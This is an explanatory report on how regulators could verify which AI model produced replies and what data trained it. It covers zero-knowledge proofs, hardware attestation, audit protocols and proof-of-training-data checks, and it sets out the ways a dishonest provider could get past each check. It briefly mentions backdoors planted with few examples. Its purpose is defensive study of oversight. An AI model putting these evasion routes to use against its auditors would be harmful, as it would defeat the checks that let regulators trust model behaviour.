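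The verifier can also check only some of the layers that produced a single reply. If it checks a random half, a company that tampered with one layer has an even chance of escaping, and five such audits would catch it 97 per cent of the time. Wang suggests checking the most influential layers first, using a score calculated from the weights. On GPT-2, half the layers chosen this way covered 65 per cent of the model's measured sensitivity, compared with 54 per cent for a random half. But the company can calculate the same scores and would know which layers the verifier was likely to skip. Wang warns that the choice has to stay hidden until the company has committed to every layer, and a predictable ranking makes that hard.

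Anchuri and colleagues go further and give up exact proof. Once their prover has committed to the numbers inside the model, the verifier picks a random number in the output layer, asks for every number that fed into it, and checks the arithmetic with the committed weights. It then picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt. This is more complicated than checking a random spot in the middle of the model, but in their experiments a false computation usually showed discrepancies only in the late layers, so a check on an early layer would probably have missed them.

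This takes the prover milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. The test provides what the paper calls other-model soundness, meaning that it detects a server that used a model whose behaviour differs substantially from the promised one. The guarantee may not cover a 4-bit copy or a light fine-tune of the promised model. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama 2 7B, no very different model passed the test, and the researchers' own attempts to forge the intermediate numbers failed. They conjecture that forgery is hard in general but have not proved it.

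The method is also not zero-knowledge. Each check reveals the weights leading into one number, typically thousands of them, so repeated audits would gradually expose a closed model. The method suits open models and closed models whose auditors may see some of the weights. Anchuri and colleagues expect that they could add secrecy and that the method would still be much faster than a full proof.

### What a valid proof leaves open

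A proof shows only that an answer came from the weights behind the commitment c, so a proof in June does not show that the regulator tested those weights in March. The company could show this by proving that its answers to the March test also came from the weights behind c.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that zkGPT, like most similar systems, cannot prove floating-point inference. The proof instead covers a rounded, whole-number version of the model. The rounding does little harm on average. Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about real text, rose from 6.520 to 6.528 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in zkLLM, and from 29.3 to 29.5 for GPT-2 in zkGPT on one standard dataset.

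Individual replies can differ even when the average is good. If the company serves patients from ordinary floating-point software but proves the whole-number version, an honest reply may contain a token that the proof does not support. Even if the two versions agreed on 99.9 per cent of tokens, only about one 2,000-token reply in seven would match throughout. The company could instead serve the whole-number version, which would make the proof exact but require new serving software and probably slow the service. The regulator should then test that version too. Alternatively, the regulator could tolerate a few mismatches, but would again need a statistical threshold.

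The claim also covers only what the parties put into A and x. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so a company that wants to hide it must commit to it and prove that it joined the prompt to the patient's question correctly. A safety filter based on another model needs its own proof. If a router sends a patient's question to a smaller model, the company cannot produce a proof against c for that reply, but the regulator will learn this only if the reply is in the sample. When the model reads a web page, a proof of inference shows what the model did with the text, not where it came from. Allen and colleagues describe separate tools that can show which site supplied the text, though not that the text is accurate.

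Research prototypes often leave parts of the computation unproven. The proof in Liang and colleagues' system begins after the program has converted the tokens into numbers, and it takes certain scaling factors as given. They say that their experiments do not verify a language model end to end.

Gong and colleagues found in July 2026 that a valid proof also does not show that the provider did as much computation as its model's declared size suggests.

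### Elliptic curves, hashes and the December announcement

Sumcheck itself needs no cryptography, because its security against a cheating prover follows from the algebra of polynomials. The unproved assumptions come from the commitments and from the hash that replaces the verifier's challenges.

zkLLM, zkGPT and NanoZK all use commitments based on elliptic curves, which are sets of points with a rule for adding one point to another. Adding a point to itself k times is easy, but working out k from the result appears to be infeasible. This is the discrete logarithm problem. zkLLM uses a curve called BLS12-381, NanoZK one called Pallas, and zkGPT one called BN254, for which Qu and colleagues claim about 100 bits of security, meaning that an attack would take roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Liang and colleagues also use BLS12-381, with a type of commitment called KZG that requires somebody to generate secret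 numbers at the start and erase them. Anyone who kept a copy could forge proofs.

Other systems rely on hash functions. Liang and colleagues list Aurora and proofs built on a test called FRI as alternatives that need no secret setup. Their own method would work with a hash-based commitment. Anchuri and colleagues use Merkle trees, which also need only a secure hash function.

If somebody learned to compute discrete logarithms on these curves, a company could open one commitment to two different sets of weights and produce accepted proofs for false replies. This would weaken the regulator's assurance more than the company's secrecy. In NanoZK, for example, the random value perfectly hides the committed numbers inside the model, whatever an attacker can compute.

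The joint statement of 5 December 2026 leaves it unclear whether this has happened, because Anthropic and OpenAI name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had referred to discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

Specialists have tried to work out which algorithms are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the agency's list of algorithms that two widely used families of 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the list shows, because the agency's earlier guidance already favoured the algorithms that the list seems to spare. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum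 Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the findings, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. His advice doesn't identify the flaw.

These proof systems don't use P-256 or Curve25519, the curves Valsorda suspects are affected. A general method for computing discrete logarithms on curves of that size would threaten all of them, but an attack specific to one family of curves might not affect the others. The announcement therefore doesn't establish whether zkLLM, zkGPT or NanoZK is broken. The two companies that know the details are also providers whose claims a verifier might want to check, though they say they have restricted access to the findings.

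Moving to NIST's post-quantum standards would not by itself make a proof system safe against quantum computers. The two that Valsorda recommends, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, cover key exchange and signatures, not proofs of computation. A regulator whose approvals last for years would do better to ask for a hash-based proof system from the start. If the company has already committed to its weights on an elliptic curve, it could make a second, hash-based commitment and prove that both contain the same weights, but it would have to do this while people still had reason to trust the curve.

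## Hardware attestation of the running model

The medical company could run its model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and have the hardware sign a report of what is running there, instead of proving its replies mathematically. A well-tuned TEE slows a model by only a few per cent, so it adds far less overhead than a zero-knowledge proof. The report also applies to the ordinary floating-point software that patients use, and it can cover the system prompt and the safety filter as well as the weights. However, the regulator has to trust the hardware, which a zero-knowledge proof does not require.

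### From a key in the chip to a signed reply

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise its signatures. In its Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the factory fuses the key into the silicon and no software can read it.
2. As the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. It adds each hash to a register that software can extend but not overwrite: new value = Hash(old value || hash of the next component). Changing any component changes the final value, which engineers call the measurement.
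3. The server software then loads the weights. They arrive too late for the start-up measurement, so Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, has the server hash them and add the result to the report. The regulator can believe this hash if it has checked the server's code, which the measurement identifies.
4. The server creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves.
5. The regulator sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the hardware signs the report.
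6. For each patient, the server signs the prompt and reply with its private key.

In symbols, the two signatures are:

```
report = Sign_chip(measurement, Hash(nonce || weight hash || server's public key))

reply signature = Sign_server(Hash(prompt) || Hash(reply))
```

In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the server hashes the weights once at start-up and signs later results with the attested key, because a separate hardware report for every inference would be slow.

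*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks on a report: the signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match a trusted reference, and the nonce must be fresh. The medical regulator must also compare the weight hash with the one from March and check the signature on the reply. If the regulator skips any of these checks, a genuine report can accompany a reply that the approved system did not produce.

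| Missing link | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| The report's key signs each reply | Get a report from an approved machine and answer patients from another |
| The private key stays inside the TEE | Copy the key and sign replies elsewhere |
| A fresh nonce | Show the March report after changing the system |
| A hash of the weights | Load different weights into the approved server |
| A tie between processor and GPU | Combine genuine reports from two different machines |

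The signature on each reply is easy to leave out because attestation usually serves a different purpose. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, after which the model's owner releases the key that decrypts the weights. This reassures a company sending its weights to a rented machine but gives a patient no evidence about any particular reply. *KNOX* (2026) links the weight hash, the input, the output and the identity of the paired GPU in one attested statement.

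### Protecting the processor and the GPU together

The server software runs on an ordinary processor, which sends most of the arithmetic to GPUs. In NVIDIA's confidential computing, the software runs in a virtual machine that Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP isolates from the operator. The GPU starts in a matching protected mode, and the processor and the GPU encrypt everything they send each other. Data inside the GPU and its memory stays unencrypted, so the arithmetic runs at full speed. NVIDIA's verification service compares the reports from both chips with reference values.

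Large models need several GPUs, and support for multi-GPU setups has changed quickly. On the Hopper generation (H100 and H200), NVIDIA offers a mode that attests eight GPUs and the four switches between them but does not encrypt the traffic on those links. The newer Blackwell B200 and B300 systems encrypt this traffic for up to eight GPUs, though the B200 needed a later driver to do so. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA promises the feature in an upcoming release, and a customer later confirms that eight GPUs work.

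The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which VentureBeat describes as a first. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that partners would begin offering it in the second half of the year. NVIDIA now says the platform's chips are in full production. Published speed tests cover at most eight GPUs, so it is still unclear how much protection slows a full rack.

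*FlashProve-Next* notes that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium chips. A provider that spreads its traffic across chips from several makers, as Anthropic said in 2025 it did with Claude, could attest only part of that traffic this way.

### How much it slows a model

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025) measured a performance loss of 4 to 8 per cent on the H100. Results for Blackwell vary much more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found losses of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found an even wider range. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found losses of 13 to 27 per cent.

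| Source | Hardware | Measure | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | Throughput | 4–8% loss |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Throughput | 1.0–7.5% loss |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Throughput | 1–3% loss when well configured, 30–40% on standard software |
| Verma and Drean | B300 and H200 | Delay between tokens | About 1% more with adapted software, 30% to over 100% more without |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Throughput | 13–27% loss |

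Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the serving software. The processor drives the GPU with a stream of short commands, and protection makes each one slower. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 15.7 microseconds per command with protection and 3.45 without it. vLLM sent about 185 commands per generation step with a nine-billion-parameter model, which added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and telling the GPU to replay it. In a synthetic test, this cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

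A busy server also spreads the fixed overhead over more requests. When Verma and Drean ran the open model Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s with unadapted vLLM, protection more than doubled the delay between tokens for a single request but increased it by 49 per cent with 32 long requests at once. Training also slows down, because the GPUs constantly exchange results. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent on eight GPUs, and Verma and Drean measured 18 to 32 per cent.

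All of these authors except Chrapek, who works at ETH Zurich, work for companies that sell confidential computing or the chips for it. They have an interest in reporting low figures, though several of them published high ones.

Even the higher costs are small enough for the company to sign every reply instead of proving a random few. The regulator could then require patients' apps to reject any unsigned reply, which would stop the company from quietly routing some patients to an unattested server. Because the company probably writes the app, the regulator should also check replies with its own software.

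### Services that offer attested inference

Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, runs every model it serves inside a TEE. Microsoft's Azure also has an attested endpoint. Bicakci reports that the endpoint runs in a TDX virtual machine, under a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. Phala Cloud, whose staff wrote *The Serialized Bridge*, offers GPU TEEs in which customers can run their own models.

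An outsider who receives a report from a service like these can check that a genuine chip signed it and that the measurement matches the value the service published. If the source code is public and always compiles to the same file, the outsider can calculate that value independently. If the report also includes a hash of the weights, anyone can check it for an open model such as Kimi K2.6 by downloading the weights and hashing them. For a closed model, only someone who has already tested the weights, as the regulator did in March, has a hash to compare it with.

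On Azure, a layer of software escapes this check. The TDX measurement there covers a Microsoft program that runs beneath the customer's own system, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone at Ritual, a company building a network of TEEs. Microsoft has published the program's source code, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy came from it, so customers of the Azure endpoint still have to trust Microsoft for that part of the system.

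### Attestable Audits

A hash of the weights is more useful if it comes with a test result. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, run both the safety test and the later service inside TEEs and use the hash to connect them. The company never shows the auditor its weights, and the auditor never shows the company the test questions, which the company could otherwise train the model to answer. The protocol has three steps:

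1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the audit, the company can send it encrypted to a TEE, which makes a smaller, lower-precision copy. The TEE signs a report containing the hashes of the original and the copy. This step is optional.
2. **Audit.** The company and the auditor each check the report from a fresh TEE and encrypt their material so that only this TEE can read it. The company sends the model, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either party's code from interfering with the measurements, and publishes the result and a signed report in a public log.
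3. **Use.** A new TEE downloads the earlier reports from the log and includes them in its own. The company loads its model, and the TEE shuts down if the hash does not match. The user checks the TEE's report, sends an encrypted prompt, and receives the reply with a fresh report that ties together the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

The user can check that last report against the public log to confirm that the audited model wrote the reply. A patient who received dangerous advice could keep the report and show it to the regulator as evidence of what the model wrote and of a gap in the audit.

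The published pseudocode for the audit mistakenly leaves the result out of the signed data, which include the hashes of the model and the test. According to the text, the report covers all three. Implementations should sign the result too, or a company could publish a false score next to a genuine report.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on four processor cores in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering multiple-choice knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. They compared the prototype with the same 4-bit model outside a TEE and with a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

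| | TEE | Four cores, no TEE | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of the TEE at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors. By its own prices, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper gives this second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio for the processor without a TEE.

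Most of that gap comes from the lack of a GPU. The TEE itself slowed the model by about a tenth, and the price doubled because the enclave needed a larger rented machine. An audit of a million tokens would cost $58 but take six days, so a regulator would probably mind the delay more than the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on protected GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but the later Blackwell measurements suggest it would cost much less. Schnabl and colleagues also wrote that protected GPUs could not work together, which is no longer true.

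Faster hardware would also reduce the need for the preparation step, which weakens the claim. If the company audits a 4-bit copy and serves the original, the reports prove that the copy came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the 4-bit copy on the multiple-choice test, though a different limit on text length may explain part of the gap.

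### What the regulator has to trust

A chip maker that signed a false certificate could make any machine look genuine. The forum post from Ritual suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys of the processors they sell, and that a government could order the companies to hand them over. The post calls this speculative.

Attestation depends on the chip maker's services as well as its chips. Intel's certificates link each report to a genuine processor, and NVIDIA's verification service checks whether a GPU's report is acceptable. When a vulnerability appears, the maker can revoke its approval of the affected version, and Imamura notes that certificates issued under that version then fail. The medical regulator might then have to repeat the March audit even though the model had not changed. The weaknesses in cryptography announced in December 2026 could cause a larger problem. If they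 affect the signature schemes used for attestation, attackers could forge reports, and a manufacturer cannot easily replace a key fused into a chip. The *Attestable Audits* prototype uses Curve25519, one of the curves that Valsorda suspects are affected, but Schnabl and colleagues say that a real system could use post-quantum methods.

The measured software can also be faulty or designed to deceive. A hash identifies a program without showing what it does, so if the server's source code is secret, the regulator learns only that a program with that hash is running. Imamura proposes compiling the secret code in one TEE and running automated checks on it in another, then using hashes to link the two reports to the running program. The prototype does only part of this, scanning a Python script for security flaws and signing the result. A developer could also run many checks and show only the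 favourable results, so Imamura advises the verifier to specify the required checks in advance.

The last assumption is that nobody with access to the machine has tampered with it. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers forged attestation reports using equipment that cost less than $1,000 (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, *Proof of Cloud*, 2025). Intel still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025).

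### When the company owns the machine

A hospital that rents a TEE from a large cloud company may reasonably accept this risk, because the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own customer and could damage its reputation by doing so. But if the medical company runs its own servers, the regulator is checking the same company that has physical access to them. That company can tamper with the hardware undisturbed, and it has a motive to do so if the approved model is more expensive or less popular than another. A standard report does not show where the machine is, so the company could attach forged reports from one server to replies from many others.

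Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence of the machine's location. Their design combines the TEE's report with a signature from a separate security chip that the data centre's owner has certified, and checks that both come from the same physical machine. They built it for Intel TDX on Google Cloud. It depends on the data centre's owner being neutral, so it would not help a regulator check Google's own model in a Google data centre.

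The forum post reports that attestations from Azure and Amazon's Nitro include the operator's signature, while those from Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines do not. Somebody could therefore run Google's published firmware at home and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix when the post appeared. The post also says that Nitro does not encrypt memory and does not protect against an Amazon insider with physical access, which undercuts Schnabl and colleagues' claim that their prototype resists physical attackers.

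A regulator could also keep a list of approved machines and reject reports from others. Intel has published a format in which an operator signs for the identity of each processor it controls, though the tools were not available when the forum post appeared. An industry alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm that particular machines are where a provider says they are. Checking every processor in person does not scale well, but it may be practical for a medical service that runs on a few dozen servers.

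A list does not stop the company from tampering with an approved machine after the visit. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests having an outside body certify the site and installing sensors that detect intruders, and cites Apple as an example. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for checking compliance with AI rules, including treaties, should be designed to reveal tampering, as nuclear safeguards are, because making tampering impossible is unrealistic. Inspectors would find the evidence only on their next visit, when patients might already have received false replies, so the interval between visits matters.

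Imamura advises keeping the machines in a neutral host's data centre, away from both parties. The company then has to trust the host with its weights. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes a result harder to fake but increases the risk to the company, because a flaw in any one TEE could expose the model.

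The regulator can also check the attestations by re-running a random sample of signed replies on a server it trusts and testing them with Token-DiFR. If a substantially different model had written the replies, the test would detect it even if every signature was valid.

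## Checking a training run from its records

The methods described so far concern the model that answers patients and cannot show whether the company trained it on the forbidden hospital records. The most direct evidence would be the training transcript, which is the company's record of the data, their order, the code, the settings, the random seeds and the saved checkpoints. The company has to start keeping this record before training begins.

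A regulator with the transcript could repeat the whole run to see whether it produces the same weights. But Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that did this routinely would have to spend as much on computing as all its AI developers combined. Most research has therefore focused on ways to check a transcript by repeating only a small part of the run.

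### Proof of learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) mainly addresses stolen models. A thief who copies the medical company's weights can claim to have trained them, but only the company has the intermediate checkpoints. In the paper's scheme, the trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which data went into each batch, a hash of those data, and the settings. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded batches, and measures the distance between the result and the next reported checkpoint. Rounding differences between chips prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts any distance below a tolerance. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) had already proposed checking a sample of the steps between hashed checkpoints.

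To save computation, the verifier repeats only the segments in which the weights moved furthest. Jia and colleagues argue that honest training tends to change the weights in small steps, while a forger who has skipped most of the work must change them in large jumps. The verifier also checks the starting weights. If they are supposed to be random, a statistical test can check that they look random. If they came from another model, that model needs its own proof. This rule could matter for the medical company, which may well have started from somebody else's open model. A transcript that begins with the open model's finished weights doesn't show what data produced them.

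Later researchers found ways to forge these proofs. According to Choi and colleagues, an attacker can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or construct training data that move the weights in whatever direction is needed to match a false training record. A dishonest company also knows from the rule about large updates where the verifier will look, so it can put undeclared data into a segment where the weights move less.

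### Why training data are harder to prove

Jia and colleagues only try to stop a forger who spends less computation than the original training run. That assumption fits a thief fairly well, but a company that wants to hide its use of hospital records has already paid for one training run and might be willing to pay as much again to produce a convincing false transcript. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, proof of training data, which must withstand any computationally feasible attack.

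Their definition starts with an honest company that trains on a dataset *D*\* with settings *M*\*. It obtains the final weights *W*\* and a witness *J*\*, meaning evidence of the computation, which in practice is the series of checkpoints. A protocol is a valid proof of training data if it meets two requirements:

- The verifier accepts the honest record (*D*\*, *M*\*, *J*\*, *W*\*) with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
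- For every feasible way of producing a false record (*D*, *M*, *J*) for the same weights, with *D* different from *D*\*, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues call their protocol a toolkit of heuristics and do not prove that it meets this definition. Its tests address two conditions, which they name faithfulness and uniqueness.

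Faithfulness means that the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced. The most reliable test is still to repeat a segment. If the company reports checkpoints Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ, and the verifier's repeat from Wᵢ₋₁ ends at Ŵᵢ, the score is

```
                     ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖
score  =  ─────────────────────────────────
          ½ × (‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)
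```

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. Suppose the reported segment and the repeat each moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 apart. The score is 0.05, which hardware noise might explain. If they ended 6 apart, the score would be 0.6, and the company would have to explain what else it did during that segment. Dividing by the distance travelled matters because a forger could otherwise invent checkpoints so close together that any of them would fall within a fixed tolerance.

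Uniqueness means that the company cannot find a different dataset that would actually lead to the same final weights. Without some restriction on how training begins, the company could easily violate this by declaring that the finished weights were its starting point.

### A seed derived from the dataset

To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take the choice of starting weights and data order away from the company. The company hashes every item in its dataset, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

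s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

Here ∘ means joining end to end. Public generators turn the seed *s* into the starting weights and the order in which training must use the data. The extra number, s_rand, lets the company run several experiments on one dataset.

If the company changes one letter in one record, it gets an unrelated seed, and therefore new starting weights and a new order for all the data. It can no longer pick starting weights near the finished model. It also can't easily construct a record that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, because it has to finalize all the records before it knows what the weights will be when training reaches that one. The argument that nobody can search for a convenient seed is informal. It relies on the observation that large networks reach many different final weights, and it fails for simple linear models, which reach the same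 final weights wherever they start.

The seed does not stop the company from declaring a clean dataset, deriving the correct seed from it, and then secretly adding hospital records during training. The verifier needs other tests to detect that.

### What a model briefly remembers

Choi and colleagues noticed that a model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and that most of this advantage soon fades. They measure it with the loss *L*, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. For a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the memorization score is

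M(d, W) = (average of L(d′, W) over validation texts d′) − L(d, W)

The validation texts come from the same dataset, but the company holds them out of training. Suppose the average validation loss before a segment is 3.30 and one record's loss is 3.28, so the record's score is 0.02. After the segment that contains the record, the two losses are 3.25 and 3.10, and the score is 0.15. The increase of 0.13 suggests that the model has just been trained on the record, since general improvement would have lowered both losses by about the same amount.

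A single record proves little, but a sample can show whether training followed the order fixed by the seed. The verifier takes 20 texts assigned to a segment and compares each one's jump with the median jump for the whole training set. If the checkpoint were unrelated to those texts, each jump would have an even chance of exceeding the median, and 15 or more of the 20 would exceed it only about 2 per cent of the time.

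The verifier can use the same scores to estimate the most that the company could have skipped in a segment. It first finds the jump size that only a tenth of the validation texts fall below. Skipped texts should also fall below this threshold a tenth of the time, while texts the model trained on should rarely fall that low. If 3 per cent of a segment's texts fall below the threshold, the company can have skipped at most about 30 per cent of the segment. Because this is an upper limit, a high figure is a reason to repeat the segment but does not prove cheating.

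### Which false records the tests detect

Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of models with up to one billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers released the exact order of the training data. The memory effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

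| False record | What the company does | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Glued runs | Joins the start of one run to the end of another that used undeclared data | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier declared data after it |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Fills that jump with weighted averages of two checkpoints | No fresh memory of the declared data |
| Skipped data | Claims more training data than it used | Too many texts with small memory jumps, then a repeat of the segment |
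| Added data | Trains on undeclared texts as well | A repeat of the segment ends in different weights |
| Chosen start or constructed data | Steers the run towards weights it already has | Starting weights or data order that do not match the seed |

They simulated all of these except the last, for which they rely on the argument about the seed. An attacker could choose interpolated checkpoints that kept the validation loss smooth, so they looked convincing by ordinary measures. But the checkpoints failed the memory test even when the verifier looked at only 1 per cent of the data.

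Added data were harder to detect. In one segment of the GPT-2 run, Choi and colleagues added either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent more text in the form of computer code. The memory test missed the addition because a verifier can only test for texts it knows about. Repeating the segment revealed the addition, and an unusually large movement in the weights showed which segment to repeat. A company could hide that movement by dropping some declared data to make room for the undeclared data. The limit on skipped data might then reveal the omission, though this limit was too loose to be useful on the smallest Pythia model.

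The new tests take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training run. For each segment, the verifier computes losses on 1 per cent of the segment's texts at two checkpoints, and on equally large samples of the validation and training texts at one checkpoint. This is equivalent to computing losses once on 4 per cent of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on the same text. The 1.3 per cent excludes repeating segments, the only test that detects added data. Repeating two of the 18 segments would take another 11 per cent of the training run's computation.

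### One bad segment in eighteen

Suppose the company put the hospital records into just one of the 18 segments, in quantities too small to move the weights unusually far. If the regulator repeats two segments at random, the chance of including that one is 2/18, or 11 per cent. For a chance of at least 95 per cent, the regulator would have to repeat all 18, because repeating 17 gives only 94 per cent.

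More frequent checkpoints help only if the undeclared data are spread out. With 1,800 short segments, a checker could repeat 200 of them using the same amount of computing. The checker would almost certainly find data scattered through a hundred segments, but would still have only an 11 per cent chance of finding data confined to one.

As with spot checks on replies, the company must not be able to predict which segments the regulator will choose. In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the trainer commits to each stage of the run in a public ledger, and a random value generated only afterwards determines which segments are checked. The chance of catching an invented segment follows the same formula as for random checks on replies. *SciCheck* also tests whether cheating can be detected from statistics of the gradients, the directions in which each batch pushes the weights. These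 statistics revealed strong tampering, but invented runs that replayed genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than honest ones, and only rerunning segments exposed them. The tests used tiny models, with at most 500,000 parameters, so the thresholds may not carry over to large language models.

### Small additions and reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol misses modest data additions in a few segments. It therefore cannot detect copyright violations, which may involve a single book, or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker can plant with very few examples. It also misses small direct edits to the weights. A company might disguise a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

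The forbidden hospital records could easily fall into this gap. Ten thousand records of 500 tokens each come to five million tokens, or about ten of the 18,000 batches in the GPT-2 run. If they were all added in one segment, they would enlarge it by 1 per cent, a fifth of the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tried on that model. The protocol would be much more useful if the regulator suspected that the company had used billions of undeclared tokens.

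Reinforcement learning is a bigger gap for the models of 2026. Developers rely heavily on it to teach leading models to reason before they answer and to carry out long tasks. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model writes this training data during the run, so the company cannot hash the data beforehand to derive a seed. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training for that reason.

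For a model trained this way, the full protocol would cover only the earlier stage, in which the model learns to predict existing text. The weights that patients use come from the later reinforcement learning stage, where the company could also use the hospital records, for example as practice cases with known diagnoses. Developers seldom say how much of their computing goes into reinforcement learning, so it is hard to estimate how much training the protocol would miss. But if even a small final stage is left out, the protocol can't show that the served weights came only from the declared data.

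The regulator could still repeat segments of reinforcement learning if the company saved the model's attempts and their scores. Choi and colleagues also describe a version for data that arrive in instalments, in which the company hashes each instalment before training on it. The company could treat each round of attempts as an instalment, but the hash would not show that the model wrote them. The regulator could check that by using Token-DiFR to test a sample of the attempts against the saved checkpoints and seeds. The experiments by Choi and colleagues do not show how well this combination would work.

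### Getting identical weights on different chips

A tolerance for hardware noise lets a dishonest company hide small changes. If honest repeats of a segment matched exactly, one undeclared record would change the hash of the segment's final weights.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got an auditor's rerun to match the original training run across three types of Nvidia chip. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer, which removes nearly all the differences between chips. A few remain where two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If the rule were to round to whole numbers, one chip might get 2.4999 and round down to 2, while another got 2.5001 and rounded up to 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This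 would cause errors for results close to a whole number. A trainer at 2.0001 rounds down to 2, but an auditor at 1.9999 who also rounded down would get 1. The trainer marks such cases so that the auditor rounds them as usual.

With this method, the auditor got exactly the same weights as the trainer for an image classifier and for a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. For GPT-2, the log was about 20 megabytes per step, and the auditor needed only a tiny fraction of it. A dishonest trainer could falsify some of the rounding decisions, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could then only choose among slightly different models, all trained on the declared data.

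The auditor in this scheme repeats the entire run. If the final hashes differ, the two sides search backwards through their checkpoints to find the first step on which they disagree, and a judge needs to examine only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single operation such as one matrix multiplication, which the judge can recompute on a modest machine. This system suits a customer who hires two or more companies to train the same model and wants the right result as long as one of them is honest. It would be expensive for the medical regulator, which would have to find another company willing to repeat the training on the same confidential data.

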